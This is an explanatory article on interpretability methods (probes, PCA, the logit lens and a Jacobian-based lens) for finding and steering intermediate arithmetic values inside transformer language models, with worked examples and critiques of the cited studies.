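# Locating and steering intermediate computations inside transformer language models

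## What an intermediate value is and where a transformer can hold it

To work out (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 = on paper, a person adds 4 and 17 to get 21, doubles that to get 42, and adds 7 to get 49. The numbers 21 and 42 are intermediate values, which a step-by-step solution needs but which appear in neither the problem nor the answer. The numbers given in the problem (4, 17, 2 and 7) are operands. A language model, a neural network trained to continue a text one piece at a time, can print 49 right after the equals sign without writing out any steps. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, want to know whether 21 and 42 exist somewhere among the numbers the network calculates, and whether its answer depends on them.

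The expression comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. In it, a lens (a tool that translates a network's internal state into a ranking of words) shows 21, 42 and 49 in that order. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, ask the same question about "2 + 3 * 3 =". Under the rules of precedence, the intermediate value is 9 and the answer is 11, while a network that worked strictly from left to right would get 5 and then 15.

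A correct answer doesn't show whether a network formed the expected intermediate values. A network could get 49 for (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 by computing 4 * 2 + 17 * 2 + 7, which forms 8 and 34 but never 21. Intermediate values are defined by a procedure, and we have to find out whether a given network follows that procedure.

The symbolic counterpart is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) use this format with varying letters, digits and signs in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. In this example, B = 5 is the intermediate value and A = 6 is the answer. Every value in these problems is a single digit, which avoids some trouble with multi-digit numbers. The equations are deliberately ordered so that B has no value yet when the first one ends.

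### Positions, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Each token occupies one position in the sequence, and at each position the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector starts as a code for the token plus a code for its position, and a stack of layers then changes it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It does no processing of its own; at any depth it is the sum of the starting code and everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

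Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, write the whole procedure out as an algorithm. With x for the vector at one position, and leaving aside some rescaling, a layer makes two additions:

x ← x + attention(x here and at all earlier positions)

x ← x + MLP(x here)

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it scores that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up transformed copies of those positions' vectors in proportion to the weights. If nearly all the weight falls on one position, the result is close to a copy of that position's transformed vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple function that, in the textbook version,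 sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that such a layer can multiply two numbers stored in the vector or look up an entry in a table. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not produce them.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

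An activation here is the vector at one layer and one position, so the places where 21 might be held form a grid of layers by positions. Attention never draws on later positions, which rules out part of the grid without inspecting any activations. In (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =, no position before the 17 can contain the sum 4 + 17. The product 42 is possible from the 2 onwards, and 49 from the last operand onwards. In the symbolic problem, the positions of "A = 1 + B" contain no information about 5 or 6 at any layer, because 2 + 3 hasn't appeared yet. The network can compute both values from the second equation onwards, or only once it reaches the question. If the problem gave B first, the network could compute A at A's equation.

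### How numbers become tokens

Depending on the model family, "17" may be one token or two. *Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that tokenizers built purely to compress web text split numbers irregularly, and that developers then imposed rules. PaLM, the first two generations of Llama, and Mistral use one token per digit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits. Newer Llama versions also have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), whereas Qwen models, which are used in many of the experiments on arithmetic, split numbers into single digits.

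*IGC* (2025) describes how Llama 3.1 8B splits numbers into chunks of three digits from the left, so 123456 becomes 123 and 456, but 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token "123" stands for 123 thousand in the first number and 1.23 million in the second, and the network has to determine which from the tokens that follow. Most experiments use numbers below 1,000, where this problem doesn't arise.

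When each digit is a separate token, no position starts with a representation of 17. At the "1", the number could still be 1, 17 or 1,700. The model can first represent 17 at the "7", and only after attention has moved information about the "1" to that position. A Llama 3 model has a single token for 17, so it has a vector for the number from the start.

The difference is larger on the output side. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) gives the example 347 + 231 = 578. A model with whole-number tokens has to produce "578" in a single forward pass, so it must determine all three digits by the last layer. A digit-by-digit model needs only the "5" in its first pass and can compute the 7 and the 8 in the next two passes, which take the digits already produced as part of their input. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues,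 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, concludes that the two kinds of model learn different tasks, even though a person would call both addition.

In the running example, a model that writes numbers digit by digit must print the "4" of 49 first. Getting it right requires the tens digit of 42 and the fact that 2 + 7 in the units column produces no carry. The model doesn't yet need the complete 49, and it might never hold the complete 42 in one place, so the search for "42" may have to become a search for a 4 and a 2. A digit-by-digit vocabulary also has no token for 21 or 42. A vector can still encode these numbers, but a method that describes activations by naming single tokens can't name them.

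### How many steps fit into one pass

In (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, the doubling depends on the result of the first addition, and the final addition depends on the result of the doubling. If the network follows this procedure, 21 has to be in the residual stream before the layer that doubles it, and 42 before the layer that adds 7. In (4 + 17) * (2 + 7), the two sums don't depend on each other, so one layer could compute both. The number of layers is fixed when the network is built (GPT-3 has 96), which limits how many dependent steps a single pass can carry out in sequence.

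Adding more positions doesn't remove this limit, because attention at a given layer draws on the other positions' vectors at that same depth. Suppose the vector at the closing bracket first contains 21 after layer 30. Attention can copy that value to a later position in layer 31 at the earliest, so only the remaining layers can use it there.

Feng and colleagues prove a version of this limit for evaluating arithmetic expressions modulo a prime, where only finitely many values occur. For any fixed number of layers and any polynomial bound on the network's width in terms of expression length, there is a length at which no such transformer with realistically limited numerical precision can directly give the right answer for every expression. The proof assumes that two classes of circuits differ in power: circuits of constant depth with gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs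 (TC⁰), and circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length (NC¹). Complexity theorists widely believe that these classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem is about what happens as expressions get longer. It gives no reason to think that three operations on small numbers are too many for a network with dozens of layers, so the network could well compute 21 and 42 within one forward pass.

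A written chain of thought removes the limit that depth sets on serial steps. The name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), where the prompts included eight examples with the steps written out and the model then wrote its own steps. Once a model has written "21", the next pass takes that token as input at the first layer and can use 21 as an operand in any layer. Each written token can thus serve as "a kind of recurrent state" (*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, 2023). Feng and colleagues show that a five-layer transformer with suitable weights can evaluate expressions of any length if it may write out the derivation. More generally, according to Li and colleagues, depth bounds the number of serial steps without a chain, and writing T tokens raises that number to T.

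A written chain of thought also complicates the search for intermediate values in the activations. A 21 found before the model prints "21" must have come from the operands in some way, but one found afterwards may be a copy of the printed text.

### Directions and projections

An activation in a large model has thousands of coordinates, and an individual coordinate need not have a meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the activation space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a network that behaves identically. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions rather than meaningful coordinates. A direction is a vector of length one. The projection of an activation onto it is a single number, found by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products.

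Three dimensions are enough to see how it works. Take the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the activation h = (15, 15, 2). The projection of h on u is

0.6 × 15 + 0.8 × 15 + 0 × 2 = 9 + 12 + 0 = 21.

If the projection on u matched the value of the bracket across many problems, u would be a direction for that value. The rest of the activation can vary without affecting the projection. For example, (27, 6, −8) also has projection 21. We can also change the projection without changing anything perpendicular to u. Adding 9u to h gives (20.4, 22.2, 2), whose projection is 30.

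Some quantities require more than one direction to represent. For example, a network might store the tens digit of 21 along one direction and the units digit along another, so that the number is a point in the plane spanned by the two directions. The space spanned by a set of directions, such as this plane, is called a subspace.

### Three questions about a value

The usual way to test whether a value is present in the activations is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the value (the sum in the bracket, say) from the activations while the network stays frozen. If the probe succeeds on problems it has not seen, the value can be read from the activations. A probe can also fail when the value is present, because the value may be in a form that the probe couldn't learn to detect from the training data it had.

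A probe can recover a value from an activation even if the network never computed it. Suppose an activation holds only copies of two operands, (4, 17, 0). A probe that adds the first two coordinates reads 21, and it makes no errors on any problem of this kind, but the addition happens in the probe. If every test problem has 2 as the multiplier and 7 as the last operand, 42 and 49 are just as easy to read from the same copies. *Copied, Mixed or Computed* (Merin, 2026) presents a set of tests for this ambiguity. One test compares problems that differ only in the operation, a + b and a − b. A computed result must change with the operation, while copies of a and b stay the same. Finding more than copies still doesn't show that the network computed the result, because a network can also mix its inputs in a generic way that makes sums and differences equally readable.

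To test whether the output depends on a value, a researcher has to change that value inside the network and leave the prompt alone. If the 21 is changed to 30 and the later steps take their input from that place, the answer should become 30 * 2 + 7 = 67. In the symbolic problem, changing B from 5 to 7 should turn the answer from 6 into 8. A value counts as used when the output changes to the number the calculation gives for the new value. A merely wrong answer is poor evidence, since damage to almost any part of a network can cause one. The result also holds only for the layers and positions that were changed, because a network may keep the same 21 at several positions and use just one of them.

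## Correlating activations with intermediate values

If a network works out a sum bracket by bracket, some part of its activations should correlate with the bracket's value across problems. *Diagnostic Classifiers* (Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema, 2016) used this idea to decide between two procedures that a network might follow, and *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) gave a longer account. Both papers studied recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a single vector forward. A transformer can go back to the vectors at earlier positions, but a recurrent network has to keep everything it still needs in that one vector, so different procedures require the vector to hold different information.

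### Running totals and stacked results

The problems were fully bracketed sums and differences of whole numbers from −10 to 10, such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), which equals −1. Training used only the final answers as targets. The best networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), recurrent networks that learn how much of their old vector to keep at each word. The vector had just 15 numbers.

The recursive strategy finishes each bracket before combining its result with the terms outside. When a new bracket opens, the network has to store the result so far and the sign in front of the bracket, then start again from zero. The cumulative strategy, which the 2016 paper calls incremental, keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It never has to set a partial result aside, but it does have to keep track of signs. In the example, two minuses apply to the 3, one of them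 outside its bracket, so the network has to add it.

| Just read | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| last bracket | −1 | −1 |

For each strategy, the researchers wrote down the value the network should hold after every word. They then trained a linear model, the diagnostic classifier (now usually called a probe), to predict that value from the network's vector at that word. They kept the model linear so that it would read values out rather than calculate them.

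The results clearly favored the running total. Across 5,000 expressions of nine numbers each, the predicted running totals had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, compared with 0.52 for the recursive values (1 is a perfect straight-line relation, 0 is none). The 0.52 is weak evidence of any recursion, because the two sequences often coincide, as they do in the first and last rows of the table. Another classifier predicted whether the cumulative strategy would add or subtract the next number. It was right 98 to 100% of the time for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% of the time for nine.

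The classifiers for the running total did well when the brackets pile up on the left, as in (((a − b) − c) − d), and badly when they pile up on the right, as in (a − (b − (c − d))). Veldhoen and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of remembering many open brackets. Hupkes and colleagues later argued that the right-hand kind should be easy for the cumulative strategy, which needs a stored sign only when a bracket closes and more numbers follow. In these expressions every bracket closes at the very end. The later reading matches the algorithm better, and it means that the network does something other than the algorithm. The predicted totals also changed gradually from word to word, while a true running total jumps at each number and stays constant in between.

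The running total describes this network better than nested results do, but the method can only rank procedures that somebody has written down, so a third procedure might fit better still.

### Principal components of a transformer

In *Tracing and Manipulating Intermediate Values in Neural Math Problem Solvers*, Matsumoto, Heinzerling and colleagues (2022) looked for intermediate values in a transformer without training a probe. They generated 200,000 equations with up to five additions and subtractions of whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, such as (154 − 38) − (290 − 67). They trained a 6-layer model on 190,000 of them and tested it on the other 10,000. The model outputs a single number rather than a series of digits. It calculates this number from the last layer's vector at a special token in front of the equation, so its attention has to draw on later positions too. Its answers were nearly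 perfect, with an R² of 0.9988 (1 would mean every prediction was exact). Matsumoto and colleagues note in their slides that training never supplied the intermediate values.

For each problem, they took the vectors of all the tokens in one layer and joined them end to end into one long vector:

H = (h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

They then ran a principal component analysis (PCA) on the long vectors. PCA finds the direction along which the vectors differ most from problem to problem, then the direction of greatest remaining difference at right angles to the first, and so on. It doesn't use the values the researchers are looking for. They kept the first ten directions, or components, which reduced each problem to ten projections per layer. Finally, they correlated each component's projections with each value in the equation and picked the best component for each value.

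For values v and projections p, with v̄ and p̄ as their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(v − v̄)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(v − v̄)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Suppose an intermediate value is 100, 200, 300 and 400 in four problems, and the projections on some component are −3, −1, 0 and 4. The values average 250, so their deviations from the mean are −150, −50, 50 and 150. The projections average 0, so their deviations are the projections themselves. Multiplying the paired deviations and adding the products gives 450 + 50 + 0 + 600 = 1,100. The squared deviations add up to 50,000 for the values and 26 for the projections, so the correlation is 1,100 / √(50,000 × 26), or about 0.96.

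For equations of the form a − (b − c), Matsumoto and colleagues report a correlation of 0.973 between b and the second component of layer 3. Correlations were high mainly in the first three layers. When they changed the projection on that layer-3 component, the model's answers shifted much as if b had changed. The layer-4 component that correlated best with b, at 0.81, had far less effect on the answers.

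Matsumoto and colleagues count b among the intermediate values, but it is an operand given in the prompt, so finding it in layer 3 doesn't show that the model has computed anything. It may not even show that the model has combined the digits of b, which it receives as separate tokens. If b is evenly distributed from 100 to 999, its first digit alone has a correlation of 0.99 with b. A component that tracked only the hundreds digit could therefore exceed the correlation of 0.973.

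Correlations with the computed value in this template, b − c, need care for another reason. If b and c vary independently over the same range, b alone has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with b − c. A component that represented only b would therefore seem to represent much of b − c.

Joining the tokens also ties the method to one template. A coordinate of H has the same meaning across problems only if each position has the same role in all of them. In (a − b) − c the brackets and numbers are in different positions, and with one token per digit, even a two-digit b would shift every token after it. The analysis therefore has to be redone for each template, and it can't show whether the same direction works for several kinds of expression. A component spread over all positions also doesn't show where in the expression the value is represented.

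### Probes for numbers, digits and angles

PCA fixes the directions first and compares them with the values afterwards. A probe searches for the direction that predicts the value best, usually at a single layer and position. With x for the activation, a linear regression probe calculates

ŷ = w · x + k

where w is a vector of weights and k a constant. Training chooses both so as to make the squared errors Σ(y − ŷ)² small, often with a penalty λ|w|² on large weights, in which case the method goes by the name of ridge regression. Dividing w by its length gives a direction in the sense of the previous section.

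Some researchers predict the logarithm of a number instead of the number itself. The probes in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) predict log₂ from the activation at the number's last token. On that scale, mistaking 100 for 200 is as large an error as mistaking 1,000 for 2,000.

The usual score for such a probe is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

which compares its squared errors with those of always guessing the average, ȳ. In the example with four problems, the best straight line predicts 123, 208, 250 and 419 for the values 100, 200, 300 and 400, and R² is 0.93 (for a single projection, it equals r²). The line misses the third value by 50, so a high R² doesn't mean that anyone could read off the exact number. On new problems R² can fall below zero, which means that the probe does worse than the average would.

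*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) reports linear probe results for a task in which the model appears to add a difference between earlier numbers to the last number in the prompt. The probes recovered the difference at the 27th token and the last number at the 57th, with R² close to 1 on new problems. When the positions were swapped, the probes did poorly, and R² for the difference was negative. The failure at the 27th token was expected, because the model can't attend to later tokens. The failure at the 57th is more informative, because the model could have copied the difference there but apparently didn't, at least not in a linear form.

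When the target is a digit, a probe can treat the ten digits as separate classes. A logistic probe has one weight vector per digit and picks the digit with the largest score:

ŷ = the digit i for which wᵢ · x is largest

An MLP probe puts a small hidden layer before these scores, so it can combine coordinates in non-linear ways. Both probes are measured by accuracy, the share of problems on which the probe picks exactly the right digit, so all wrong digits count equally, however close they are to the right one.

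A circular probe predicts an angle. It has two weight vectors, which project the activation onto a plane, and it converts the direction of the resulting point, seen from the origin, into a digit:

θ = atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x), ŷ = 10 θ / 2π

Here atan2 takes a point's vertical coordinate first and its horizontal coordinate second, and returns the point's angle. If the two projections are 0.59 and −0.81, the angle is 144 degrees. Each digit takes up 36 degrees, so the probe outputs 4. The digits 9 and 0 are next to each other on this scale.

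Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, compared all four types on Gemma 2 2B, a small model that writes numbers digit by digit. Their prompts asked for the sum of two three-digit numbers, with the sum always below 1,000. They trained probes on the activation at the equals sign to predict the first digit the model was about to write. The model gets only about 1% of these sums wrong, so they deliberately collected errors to build a set of 800 problems, balanced between right and wrong answers and across the eight possible first digits, 2 to 9. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

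On the 240 held-out problems, the circular, logistic and MLP probes improved from layer to layer and levelled off at around 92% in the last four or five of the 26 layers. The linear regression probe did poorly in every layer, although earlier work, including that of Zhu and colleagues, had read numbers linearly. It did poorly because of how the digits were laid out, not because they were missing. Linear regression needs the digits to lie in order along one line, but Sun and colleagues' PCA plots show them in a rough circle, and projecting a circle onto a line puts digits from opposite sides on top of each other. The logistic probe is nearly as simple, but it only needs, for each digit, a direction in which that digit lies farthest out, and every point on a circle has one.

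Sun and colleagues also trained the same three probes to predict the first digit of the correct sum, and all three reached over 90% accuracy. A probe that recovered only the model's upcoming output would have been right on about half of these problems. The activations therefore hold information about the correct answer even when the model writes a wrong one.

The probes may have added the operands themselves instead of reading the sum from the activations. Sun and colleagues trained MLP probes at layer 5 that read the operands' digits with 88 to 100% accuracy, but no probe could predict the sum well that early. This is evidence against a probe adding whenever it has the operands, though 560 training problems may be too few to learn addition from the way layer 5 represents them. Sun and colleagues cautiously interpret the probes as sharpening partial, noisy information about the result that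 is already in the activations.

They then trained detectors to predict whether the model's first digit will be wrong. The best was nearly 95% accurate on bare sums. Without further training, the detectors were about 85% accurate on single steps inside written solutions to word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. In both settings, the model writes the probed number immediately afterwards, so the study shows that probes can read the results of additions but doesn't test this for values the model never writes.

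### What a good score can hide

A linear probe with at least as many weights as training problems can usually fit any labels, so its score on those problems is worthless. Researchers therefore test it on unseen problems, which means splitting the data by problem rather than by activation. *Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses ridge probes to read running totals at several stages of each calculation, and it keeps all stages of an expression together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe could score well by recognising expressions from the training set.

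A different type of problem is a harder test for a probe than new problems of the same type, which still share the template, the range of numbers and any regularities these bring. Sun and colleagues trained probes on bare additions and applied them to reasoning in free prose. The logistic and MLP probes still predicted the model's next digit with 87% and 85% accuracy. The circular probe's accuracy fell to 66%, and to 49% for the correct digit, so the circle seems to be only part of what the other two rely on. Linear regression was 3% accurate, which is worse than guessing.

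A powerful probe may also learn the task itself from whatever the activations contain. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with random labels. The probes predicted parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary was given a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because these labels are random, a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

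A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the MLP learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points.

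Researchers disagree about how to build the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control always gives a word the same label, whereas a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. It argues that the best possible solution to the control is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it nothing like the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the activations come from a randomly initialised model. The control score thus depends on the activations as well as on the probe, which makes selectivity a poor basis for comparing two networks.

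Later studies adapt the control to the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes separate activations that lead to success from those that lead to failure, which a probe could do just by detecting an activation's position in the text. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any link with the particular question. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score. *Register Tokens* shuffles labels across all training problems, 20 times. Nothing learned from these shuffled labels helps on new problems, so this control measures chance performance rather than the probe's capacity to memorise.

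A probe for a sum can have high selectivity even when the network has added nothing. For example, the probe that reads 21 from the copied operands in (4, 17, 0) would fail on random labels, so its selectivity would be very high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, which is too strong a conclusion for sums.

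Another baseline is an untrained network of the same design. Its weights are random, so it can't have learned a procedure, and whatever a probe reads from it must come from the inputs and the way the layers mix them. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained network, within a point of its score on ELMo. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish, because the researchers deliberately left many statistical tests uncorrected. The paper repeats the exercise with a randomly initialised language model and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several principal components correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 passes the usual threshold, so a chance correlation like these can't explain Matsumoto and colleagues'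 0.973. But an untrained network could still carry a good deal of information about b, because b is in its input, and Matsumoto and colleagues don't report a comparison with one.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, compared linear probes on small transformers before and after training on an arithmetic task. The task was to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The textbook solution computes Bᴰ and N/Bᴰ as intermediate values. After training, the probes predicted Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00, N/Bᴰ with 0.96, and the answer with 0.94. They could do much of this before training. For Bᴰ, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained network's R² and a perfect score. For N/Bᴰ, it never closed more than about a third of the gap, so an R² of 0.96 after training implies roughly 0.94 or more before it.

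Darade and Thorat also regressed each value on the raw N, B and D, without using the network. This gave an R² of 0.25 for Bᴰ, 0.50 for the quotient and 0.33 for the answer. The baseline controls for values that are easy to predict merely because they rise and fall with the inputs. The result for the quotient looks impressive against this baseline, but the untrained networks show that generic mixing of the inputs accounts for nearly all of it, so both baselines are needed.

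No linear probe for a sum can beat a baseline regression on the operands. The sum a + b is an exact linear function of a and b, so the regression has an R² of 1. The baseline is also strong for products. If a and b are drawn independently and uniformly from the integers 1 to 9, the best linear prediction of a × b is 5a + 5b − 25, which has an R² of 0.88 even though it never multiplies a by b. A probe that predicts the product with an R² of 0.90 improves on that baseline by only 0.02.

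## Reading intermediate values through the model's own vocabulary

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can learn to add the operands itself. A lens avoids this problem by applying the model's own output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer and ranking every token in the vocabulary. The lens isn't trained to find 21 or 42, so if 21 ranks first among tens of thousands of tokens, the lens is very unlikely to have learned to add 4 and 17.

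### The logit lens

The simplest version is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020. A logit is the score of a token before the model converts scores into probabilities. With h for the activation, W for the output matrix and norm for the rescaling just before it, the readout is

scores = W · norm(h)

The lens applies the model's last step at an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. It needs no training because it uses the model's own W and rescaling.

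This is reasonable because additions to the residual stream normally persist. If one layer adds a vector that W translates as "21", the logit lens can detect it from then on. But a middle layer may store 21 in a form that W doesn't translate as "21" until later layers convert it. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and W scores "cat" by the first and "21" by the second. If the middle layer stores 21 as (3, 0), the logit lens gives "cat" a score of 3 and "21" a score of 0, even if later layers would turn (3, 0) into (0, 6). The readout tends to make less sense at earlier layers because more conversion is still to come.

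*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", and the unstated intermediate step is the spider. In the lower layers shown, the lens gives ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, shortly before "eight" appears at layer 29.

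### Two-step expressions in a small Llama model

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues used the logit lens on problems like 2 + 3 * 3. Each problem combined three operands from 1 to 9 with one addition or subtraction and one multiplication or division, with or without brackets. They kept only problems whose values were all positive whole numbers. An instruction-tuned LLaMA 3.2-3B answered 4,401 of the 8,547 problems correctly, and they analysed only those 4,401.

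In 2,799 of the 4,401 problems (63.6%), the intermediate value became the highest-ranked token at some layer. This happened in layers 16 to 27, most often around layers 18 and 19. The researchers also applied the output matrix just before and just after the MLP in the layer where the value first ranked highest. In every case it ranked highest only after the MLP, and they conclude that the MLP produces the value. However, the lens can't be used to confirm this, because attention may have delivered the 9 in a different form, which the MLP then converted into the one the output matrix translates.

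It's also hard to judge 63.6% without knowing how often unneeded numbers come out on top, such as the 5 you get in 2 + 3 * 3 by adding first. The paper's main text gives no rate for such numbers. Some hits may also be copies of operands, since the design allows problems like 3 + 4 * 1, where the intermediate value 4 is already in the prompt. But the 1,602 problems without a hit don't show that the model skipped the step, because the value may have been present in a form the lens misses. A linear probe did much better than the lens, recovering the intermediate values with a high R² right after layer 0, but a probe that early may well be combining the operands itself.

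The model needs attention in the early layers to get these problems right. When the researchers set the attention output of layer 0 to zero, 95.7% of the answers became wrong. The figures were 42.2%, 21.1% and 24.2% for layers 1, 5 and 7, and removing attention after layer 19 had little effect. This is consistent with the model gathering operands and operators early and having a result in a form it can output only from layer 16 on.

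Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues report two further results on precedence, both weaker than they look. A logistic probe at the operator's position predicted with 100% accuracy whether the model should apply that operator first or second. But attention can't use later tokens. If the star and the bracket are separate tokens, the activations at the star are identical in 2 * 3 + 4 and 2 * (3 + 4), even though the multiplication comes first in one and second in the other. No probe could get both right, so the perfect score suggests that the test set had few or no such pairs.

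For the other result, they swapped single coordinates of the activations at "+" and "*" until the model scored the answer from the wrong order of operations above the correct one, such as 15 for 2 + 3 * 3. Swapping the signs themselves would give 2 * 3 + 3 = 9, so the change isn't just a swap of the signs. However, they chose the coordinates by how much each raised the wrong answer's score, and report success "in multiple instances" without giving a rate.

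### What attention and the MLPs add

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied the logit lens after every attention step and every MLP in two older models, GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-2 XL. Most prompts asked for one addition or subtraction, such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", with numbers up to 520, which both models represent as single tokens. GPT-NeoX-20B got 97% of the small additions and 79% of the large ones right, while GPT-2 XL got 8% and 0%.

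In GPT-NeoX-20B, the readouts at the last token were very different after attention and after the MLPs. After the attention steps at layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, numbers made up 87 to 99% of the probability. The first operand was the top token after some attention step in 49% of the large additions, and the second in 45%. Neither operand appeared among the top tokens after any MLP. The correct sum appeared after the MLPs at around layers 35 to 40 of 44, or from layer 26 for small numbers. In GPT-2 XL, the readouts after attention and after the MLPs were similar, and operands were visible after both.

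Baeumel and colleagues suggest that this division of labour is crucial for arithmetic. The evidence for that is thin, because they compared only one good model with one bad one, and the two also differ in size and training. They also found that in 64% of cases only one of the two operands ever became the top token. They propose that the model treats the visible operand as the argument of a function and gradually transforms the other, which it represents less explicitly. The second operand may instead be in a form that the logit lens can't read.

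In their own results, the plus sign became the lens's top token at layer 37 in 97.6% of the large additions. But replacing the attention output at layer 14 with the output from the matching subtraction lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. The model was therefore already using the operator more than twenty layers before the lens showed it.

GPT-NeoX-20B got at most 12% of the three-operand problems, such as 75 + 16 − 48, right in any of the four sets, which made the experiment less useful for finding intermediate values. In 62% of the problems, at most one operand became visible after an attention step. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that this may explain the failures, though the same lens also missed operands in sums that the model got right.

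### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces a lens that corrects for the conversion still to come. Suppose we change the activation h at layer ℓ and position t by a small amount δ. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at position t and at later positions t′. For small changes the relation is nearly linear:

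change in h(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] · δ

The term in square brackets is the Jacobian. It is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in coordinate i of the final vector for each unit of change in coordinate j of the earlier one. The researchers calculate it on a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens and average it over sequences, over starting positions t and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

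J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

This gives one matrix per layer, and the lens applies it before the output matrix:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

Softmax converts scores into probabilities. In the example with two coordinates, later layers might add twice the first coordinate to the second, then erase the first. J then has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 1), and it turns (3, 0) into (0, 6). After this correction, "21" scores 6 and "cat" scores 0. If J is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the formula becomes the logit lens. The two methods agree closely in the last layers, where little conversion remains.

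Averaging the Jacobian over many texts lets the lens name an intermediate value. In (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, strengthening the 21 affects the output mainly through the doubling and the final addition, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would partly translate 21 into its effects on the answer. In other texts, the same direction might represent a date or a page number. Across these contexts, strengthening the direction makes the model more likely to write "21", now or later, and the average keeps this shared effect. Including later positions also helps the lens pick up content that the model represents now for use several tokens later.

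The method's obvious weakness is that it applies a formula for small changes to the whole activation. The readout is therefore an approximation, and a token's high rank still has to be tested by changing the activation. The method isn't very sensitive to the amount of text. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten sequences were enough to beat the other lenses.

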